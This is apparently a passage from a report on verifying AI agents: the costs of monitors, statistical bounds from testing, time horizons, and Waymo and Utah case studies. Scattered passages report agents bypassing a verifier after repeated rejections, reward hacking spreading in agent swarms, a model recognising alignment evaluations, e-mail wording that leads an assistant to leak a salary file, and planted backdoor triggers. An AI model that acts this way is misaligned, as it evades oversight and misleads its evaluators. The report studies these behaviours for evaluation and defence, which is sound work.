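CaMeL protects the user's request from outsiders, but it does not guarantee that the first model understood the request or wrote a sensible program. That model also cannot adapt its program to text it never sees, so the design prevents the assistant from carrying out a request such as "do whatever Anna's e-mail says".

### What blocking costs

Tests of a monitor must also measure how much useful work the agent still completes. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that a verifier intercepted 94 per cent of the agent's non-compliant actions in one setting, but that in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both correctly and safely. The agents often took other unsafe routes to the goal.

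The study tested two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from an earlier version of the tests in the table. It compared an agent that called its tools directly with two designs in which a verifier checked each action first. In one design, the verifier also had the company's rules in its instructions. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it. Each model attempted every task three times with each design, for a total of 2,970 runs, and a separate program audited the runs for violations. The verifier designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct agent.

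Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding from a single study in their survey, but rate its certainty "Very Low", the lowest of four levels. On their scale, this means the true figures are likely to be substantially different from those reported. They chose this rating because the study reports no confidence intervals for the two main figures, it covers only one kind of task, and nobody has repeated it.

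A more basic reason not to attribute the result to blocking is that the same models could rarely complete these tasks safely even without a verifier. They did so in between 0 and 2.6 per cent of tasks without one and between 0 and 5.3 per cent with one, and the verifier did not lower the figure for any combination of model and task set. Newer models do much better even without a monitor. In the tests of *Soteria*, which used newer versions of the tasks and different rules, they safely completed between 20 and 52 per cent of the airline and shop tasks without one.

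The verifier was also a poor example of a monitor. It was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so nobody could prove that it was correct. It clearly missed many violations. The larger model completed 21.5 per cent of the shop tasks under the verifier with the rules, and nearly all of these completed runs contained a violation. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal went through anyway, which let the agent bypass the monitor, but this happened in only 28 runs and hardly affected the results.

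Other studies show more clearly how checking affects the share of tasks an agent completes. In the household tests of Wang and colleagues, the share of harmless tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The table for Opus 4.6 shows a larger drop in the shop, where the share of tasks completed in any way fell from 53.5 per cent to 44.7 with AgentSpec and 35.1 with behavioural contracts. These figures come from a single attempt at each task. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec instead raised the share of completed airline tasks from 48 to 60 per cent.

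Blocking a wrong action can help an agent succeed, because that action may make its task impossible. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong reservation may be unable to restore it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that a few short checks on a call's arguments and the database's state can raise task success by preventing such mistakes. These checks are ordinary programs, so they are much easier to verify than a language model acting as a judge.

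A good plan further reduces the number of tasks an agent fails because of monitoring, since a blocked agent then knows what else it can do, but it doesn't eliminate these failures everywhere. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2 per cent of the tasks without a monitor and 18.6 per cent with *Soteria*. Opus broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without a monitor, so an owner who cares about the rules would still prefer to use one.

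## Bounding the failure rate by testing

A monitor prevents only the failures that its rules describe. When nobody can describe a failure in a formula or prove it impossible, the owners can run the agent many times and count how often it fails. They can then claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the agent fails with probability at most p per trial, rather than that it never fails. A trial can be an action, a task, an hour or a mile.

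### What a clean record shows

Suppose that an agent fails each trial with the same probability p, and that the result of one trial does not change the chances in another. The agent then gets through n trials without a failure with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out every value of p that would have produced it less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is

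p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. If the agent fails once in the n trials, the 95 per cent limit rises to 4.7/n, and if it fails twice, to 6.3/n.

A confidence level of 95 per cent means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more passes a test of 300 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. It isn't the probability that an agent that has passed is good enough, which also depends on which agents take the test. If a company tests only agents that fail 2 per cent of the time, every agent that passes still has a failure rate above 1 per cent.

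The test also often rejects agents that meet the claim. An agent that fails once in 200 trials on average has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate almost thirty times lower than the claim allows.

Developers may be tempted to change the agent after a failure and restart the count. If they test ten versions this way, and each fails 1 per cent of the time, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The confidence level is then meaningless unless they also report the earlier attempts.

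### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why such a strict target is reasonable. If each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 had one system that just met the target, the fleet would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

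To support the target by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, of operation without a failure. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would take 34 years.

Deaths on the road are more frequent, but still too rare for testing before release to bound their rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) start from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

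Even a very safe fleet may well have a fatal crash in that distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far it would have to drive to measure its death rate. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires counting about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate. Crash statistics for today's driverless cars are therefore much better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

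### Shortcuts that don't shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examine several ways around these numbers. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. A straight line fits the logarithms of these rates well, and extending it predicts how many more repairs the program needs.

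The target in their example is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs per second. The line reaches this target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault appears less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

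Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also note that a repair can introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and that ruling this out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

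Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every team.

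Butler and Finelli show that no feasible test can settle whether the versions are independent enough. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails hundreds of times more often than calculated, but a hundred years of testing would probably not include a single joint failure. The case for independence is even weaker for several copies of one language model that check each other's work, since they have the same training.

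Faster tests help with systems that receive inputs infrequently, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second can go through centuries of use in hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing such a system to the same target would take 1.3 years, or 16 days if it received one input a month. A flight controller cannot benefit, because it processes ten or more inputs every second. An agent that rarely makes serious decisions can benefit if its developers have a realistic copy of its environment and a quick way to tell whether each decision was right.

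### What prior evidence adds

Before engineers test a car on the road, they design it carefully, run simulations and perhaps prove that its monitor is correct. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in a prior, which states how probable each failure rate is before the road test, and then update the prior with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first calculate what happens with a prior that represents almost complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another t hours without one is

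t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, must essentially believe this before the test begins.

The prior therefore needs justification, and a development method's past success provides less than it seems to. If a company has built ten systems by one method and all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Experts also find it hard to give a probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that such claims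 will continue to rely on expert judgment and look for conservative ways to use it. The approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, requires only one or two beliefs from experts and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else.

Suppose that engineers believe, with probability θ, that their cars cause at most one death per billion miles. They want to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below the human one, b = 1.09 per 100 million miles. The worst prior that agrees with their belief puts probability θ on a rate of exactly p₀ = 1 per billion, and the rest on a rate just above b, where a clean record says least against it. After n miles without a death, they can make the claim if

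((1 − θ)/θ) × e^(−(b − p₀)n) ≤ 5/95.

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 297 million |
| 80 per cent | 157 million |
| 90 per cent | 75 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

If the engineers start with 50 per cent confidence, they must drive slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 50 per cent. If they start with 90 per cent, they need only about a quarter of that distance. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues using a Bayesian approach. He considers this approach more realistic, but stresses that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence people can justify beforehand.

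This is one practical use for the proofs in the earlier sections. A proof that a monitor keeps the car inside its envelope is a reason for high prior confidence, as long as the engineers lower that confidence to allow for wet roads, faulty sensors and bugs in unproved code. If they claim 95 per cent confidence without good reason and follow the table, they will skip the test that might have shown they were wrong.

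Standards bodies have accepted that testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates this low. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors because the available estimates were not trustworthy enough, and called for good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In the early 1990s, British nuclear inspectors' guidelines never credited safety software with a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate equipment.

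### From single actions to whole tasks

Language-model agents mostly have less ambitious targets, and testing can reach some of them. But a failure rate that sounds low for one action can be very high for a task. If an agent gets each action wrong with probability 0.1 per cent, independently, and one wrong action ruins the task, a task of 1,000 actions fails with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

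To fail no more than 1 per cent of 1,000-action tasks, the agent can get at most about one action in 100,000 wrong. Supporting this rate by testing takes 300,000 actions without an error, or 300 tasks without a failure.

Counting tasks is safer than counting actions, because the result of one action often affects the next. For instance, an agent may misread a file and then make five mistakes because of it. Counting tasks only requires the tasks to be independent of each other, not the actions within them. But the resulting bound doesn't cover tasks longer than those tested. If the agent's next job takes 10,000 actions, the owners have to either assume something about how errors accumulate or test again.

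The 63 per cent is too pessimistic if errors come in bunches. If the agent averages one error per 1,000 actions but always makes ten at a time, only about 10 per cent of the tasks contain an error. The limit of one in 100,000 holds whether or not errors are independent, because the probability that at least one of 1,000 actions fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can't recover from errors. An agent that corrects 99 out of 100 of its errors in time can make one error per 1,000 actions and still fail only 1 per cent of the tasks. A coding agent can often correct an error by running tests and editing the file again, but it can't take back an e-mail it has sent.

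### What a 27-hour time horizon implies

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a single number, the time horizon, to summarise how long a task an agent can handle. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The time horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

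An owner who can accept one failure in a hundred needs to know the task length at which the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves every 27 hours, so a task of t hours succeeds with probability 2^(−t/27). This is 99 per cent when t is 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes.

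The data do not fit a constant failure rate well. At a constant rate, an agent's 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found about a fifth. Toby Ord, who had proposed the constant rate as a starting point, withdrew it after a new analysis of METR's data. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) reports that every model's chance of failing per minute is highest early in a task and then falls.

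Agents do better than a constant failure rate predicts on tasks beyond their horizon and worse on short tasks, which are the ones that matter for 99 per cent reliability. One possible explanation is that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. This would produce the pattern even if the rate were constant within each task, because hard tasks cause failures even when they are short, and the agent's successes on long tasks are mostly on easy ones.

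Ord discusses two curves that fit better, the logistic curve that METR uses and the Weibull curve, which is standard in survival studies. For the logistic curve, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6, which means the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. The Weibull curve has an exponent k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. Most models have a k of about 0.6. The table applies these typical values to a horizon of 27 hours.

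| Assumed curve | Task length for 80 per cent success | Task length for 99 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

The three curves agree at 50 per cent and differ by a factor of about 17 at 99 per cent. In Ord's example, the Weibull curve's 99 per cent horizon is one twentieth of the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that nobody knows the 99 per cent horizons.

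Task length may also be the wrong thing to measure here. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a particular relation between length and difficulty. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. The figures of 8 and 23 minutes are both in this range, so an agent that is unreliable on 23-minute tasks may be about as unreliable on 3-minute tasks.

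The 27-hour horizon is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, studied how errors in the human times affect the results. The estimated speed of progress hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62.

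A direct test would not require choosing a curve, but the agent would have to complete 300 different tasks of about the same length without a failure. Fithian's 228 tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, and running each one several times would not help much because it adds no new situations.

### When test results apply to real use

A limit of 3/n applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in that use. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, noting that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. For ACAS Xu, millions of random simulations were misleading about which speeds were safe.

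If the tests omit some real situations, in the worst case the agent fails in all of them. Suppose the owners have established by testing an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, but one in 200 real tasks is of a kind they never tested. The upper bound for real use is then about 1.5 per cent, and more tests of the old kind cannot bring it below 0.5 per cent.

Recent comparisons suggest that AI agents perform much worse in real work than in tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, although two lead its index of benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates are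 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Not all of this gap is a loss of reliability, because the companies measure messier work in their own ways, but an owner who relied on the benchmark figure would still greatly overestimate the horizon for such work.

The trials also have to be independent, and they may not be if agents can see one another's work. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

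An owner who tests agents one at a time and then uses them in teams would miss this. Testing them in teams helps, but each team then counts as only one trial. If 300 agents work in ten teams whose members either all behave or all cheat, finding no cheating in any team shows only that fewer than 26 per cent of teams cheat.

Language models can recognise signs of a test, whereas ordinary software behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it, unless its programmers arranged otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

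A model that suspects a test may still act as it would in real use. But if the owners cannot rule out that suspicion improves its behaviour, they can use only the remaining 4 per cent of trials to judge how it acts without suspicion. Of 300 trials, that leaves 12, and 12 trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 22 per cent. Running more trials of the same kind would lower that limit slowly. It is better to make the tests resemble real use more closely and to check samples of the real work.

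Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is choosing the situations to cause a failure. Suppose one ordinary e-mail in a million happens to contain wording that makes the office assistant send out the salary file. An attacker who discovers that wording can use it every day, and so controls the failure rate. Even an attack that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. Against attackers, owners need guarantees that hold for every input, such as the one they get by keeping the salary file out of the assistant's isolated environment.

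These limits also apply only to one version of the agent in one environment. When a company replaces the model or adds a tool, the old trials become prior evidence about the new version, and how much they count depends on how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

### Learning about rare failures from fewer trials

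Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them, for example by having a program vary a prompt until the agent misbehaves. This reveals what needs fixing, but it doesn't measure how often a failure would occur in use, because the failure may depend on a prompt that no user would write. If the search finds nothing, the agent may still fail on prompts that the search didn't try.

Developers can use a search for failures to measure the failure rate if they know how common each kind of situation is. Suppose one journey in 1,000 takes place on ice. After 300 icy journeys without a crash, the crash rate on ice is below 1 per cent, so ice adds at most one crash per 100,000 journeys to the total. Random testing would have needed about 300,000 journeys to include that many icy ones. Bounding the total crash rate also requires evidence about the other 999 journeys in every 1,000, which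 could be a proof that assumes a dry road.

One success in a situation is also weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when a question counted only if they answered it correctly every time, over repeated tries and close variants. The second score is lower because models sometimes fail on questions that they have answered correctly before. Selecting questions this way lowers both scores compared with ordinary easy questions, but the gap shows that a test with one try per question can miss many of a model's weak points.

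Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that have not happened yet. A language model's output is random, so each query has its own probability of producing a given bad answer. They estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of one particular answer. A query that has produced only harmless answers so far may have a one in a million or a one in a hundred chance of producing a bad one, and the difference matters when the model answers billions of queries.

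The method uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the test, those with the highest probability p. It converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. A result from extreme value theory suggests that these points lie close to a straight line. The method extends the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to real use.

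For example, suppose the most dangerous query in every 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in every 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about one in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer can predict these risks even though no query in the test had a probability above a few in ten thousand.

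Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. Some of the other predictions were very far off, so the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

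They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether different instructions could lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as acquiring power or avoiding a shutdown. Here the predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's answers to these questions may differ from what it does as an agent with tools.

Another of their results concerns the combined risk of many queries. Even if each query is unlikely to produce a dangerous answer, it can be nearly certain that at least one will. The calculation is the same as for a task of 1,000 actions, but with millions of users instead of actions.

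These forecasts have no confidence level. The line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual queries can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked predictions only for use up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method also cannot predict a failure whose trigger resembles nothing in the test, such as a secret phrase that someone planted during training, because the scores of ordinary queries give no information about it.

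### Prescriptions in Utah

A medical trial that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 shows what these numbers mean in practice. An AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without the patient visiting a doctor. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review each decision after it is made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

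Suppose the physicians find no errors. After 100 patients, the state can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent of the prescriptions are wrong. After 500, the limit is 0.6 per cent. If the system then treats 10,000 people, up to 60 wrong prescriptions would be consistent with that result. One error among the 500 would raise the limit to just under 1 per cent.

The 500 reviews are likely to detect common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If one prescription in 50 is wrong, the reviews are almost certain to include a wrong one, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 61 per cent chance that they include none. It would take 3,000 correct prescriptions to support a limit of one error in 1,000. If the physicians check 50 a week after the first 500 patients, they will reach that number in just under a year, provided the company doesn't change the system in the meantime.

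The limits also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they miss half of them, 500 clean reviews support only a limit of 1.2 per cent. They could easily miss that many if they see the same incomplete answers and photographs as the system, or if bad reactions appear only weeks later. Later patients may also differ from the first 500. Some will have learned from others which answers lead to a prescription, and a weekly sample will detect such a change only if the change or the sample is large.

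The list of treatments the system can prescribe is therefore patients' main protection against rare errors. An error rate of 0.6 per cent may be tolerable when the likely result is an unsuitable cream, but it would not be if the system could prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

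## Requiring the agent to do no worse than a human

Whether it is acceptable to get 0.6 per cent of prescriptions wrong depends partly on how often doctors make the same errors. If doctors do worse, switching the AI system off would harm patients. Owners and regulators can therefore compare an agent with a human baseline, the measured performance of people in the same situations. If D is a distribution of situations, such as ordinary driving on the streets of Phoenix, the criterion is

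(agent's failure rate in D) ≤ (human failure rate in D).

The agent's failure rate and the human rate must use the same unit, such as a mile or a task, and the same definition of failure. Suppose people have b failures per mile. Over m miles, an agent as good as people would have about bm failures. The agent passes if it has so few failures that the chance of an agent no better than people having that few is below 5 per cent. For example, if people have two crashes per million miles and the agent drives five million, an agent as good as people would have about ten crashes, and the agent passes with four or fewer.

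This test needs no list of the agent's actions and no environment model. The agent drives on real roads, with traffic, rain and confusing signs, and testers count the failures. Unlike the author of a specification, they don't have to foresee how a failure might happen. But the result covers only the kinds of situation that occurred during the count, and measuring rare failures still takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

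### The record of one driverless fleet

Driving has the best human baseline of any job an agent does, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. The largest American fleet of driverless taxis belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, which compares their crashes with those of all human drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the same areas. Its percentages imply these counts:

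| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent |

The first reduction is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. The usual 95 per cent interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent. The same calculation for injury crashes gives 79 to 85 per cent. Both intervals treat the human rate as exact. People drive so many miles that chance hardly affects their rate, but the method analysts use to estimate it can be wrong.

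The reduction varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver probably hit the Waymo car, which can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

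That detail comes from an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 with 222 billion human miles. In 13 two-vehicle crashes someone ran into the back of a Waymo car, and in two the Waymo car ran into the back of the other vehicle. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). The researchers had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule makes companies report it. Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

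Waymo's own method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later one extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re led another analysis, in collaboration with Waymo, that used insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. These sources have different weaknesses but similar results, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than the average driver on ordinary city streets.

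### How the counting decides the answer

The same data can also make the cars look worse than people. Until June 2025, American companies had to report any contact involving a driverless car, however slight. Teoh and colleagues removed incidents on private land and events that weren't crashes, which left 372 reports about Waymo cars with no driver, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles in police records, so by that comparison Waymo crashes 83 per cent more often.

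But people don't call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate, whereas counting all 372 put the cars 83 per cent above it. Their judgement is subjective, though they counted the doubtful cases against the cars.

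Another mistake is to compare the number of crashes with the number of crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record measures how often each vehicle crashes. Since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, comparing that record with the number of human crashes per mile makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

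The human baseline also depends on which streets it covers. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the difference is that Waymo raises its rate by almost half to correct for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Waymo also weights the human rate by where its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense districts, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Weighting is right in principle, because the criterion compares the agent with a human in the same situations, but it makes the result for one city depend on a model of crash risk. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90 per cent by Waymo's figures and 76 per cent by those of Teoh and colleagues.

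The requirement also depends on which human the agent is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2 per cent of the miles and cause 30 per cent of the deaths. The death rate of everyone else is then 71 per cent of the average, so an agent 20 per cent better than the average driver would be worse than a sober one. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is large enough that a correction of this size would still leave a reduction. Compared with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, Waymo's reductions in insurance claims are 86 and 90 per cent. Nobody can calculate an exact rate for sober drivers or taxi drivers in these cities, because there are no public records of how far they drive.

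A commenter on the essay *Humans are very reliable agents* suggested comparing the agent with the people it replaces. A robotaxi that replaces a taxi should be compared with taxi drivers, who are rarely drunk. If it takes home someone who would otherwise have driven after drinking at a party, even the average driver is too strict a baseline. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the human bar far too low. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, makes the opposite complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

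Rates per mile favour robotaxis in one respect, because the cars often drive empty. Of the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody in it, and 81 per cent of these caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car had passengers. In a rate per passenger trip, empty miles would add crashes but no trips. Extra traffic can also cancel some of the safety benefit, although a fleet with a fifth of the human injury rate would have to drive five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries rose.

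### Whether the miles suffice for deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a single death to show that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's total is now close to that minimum.

In the local data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is twice the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal involvements in the distance Waymo has driven. Over that distance, a fleet would pass the test with at most one fatal crash and narrowly fail with two. Waymo's published total of three crashes combines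 those with serious injuries and those with deaths, so Waymo could pass or fail. The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes makes it likely that there were also fewer deaths, but does not prove it.

Simulations can add some evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how the environment is simulated, just as a proof would depend on how it is modelled.

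### Failures that the crash rate misses

Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways, where it expanded its service in 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay area drove between the cones into closed lanes (The Washington Times, 2026). One passenger said his car went down the construction lane at 70 miles per hour. According to the recall notice that followed, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

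The problem continued after the recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and has temporarily removed their ability to use freeways. A second recall covers cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

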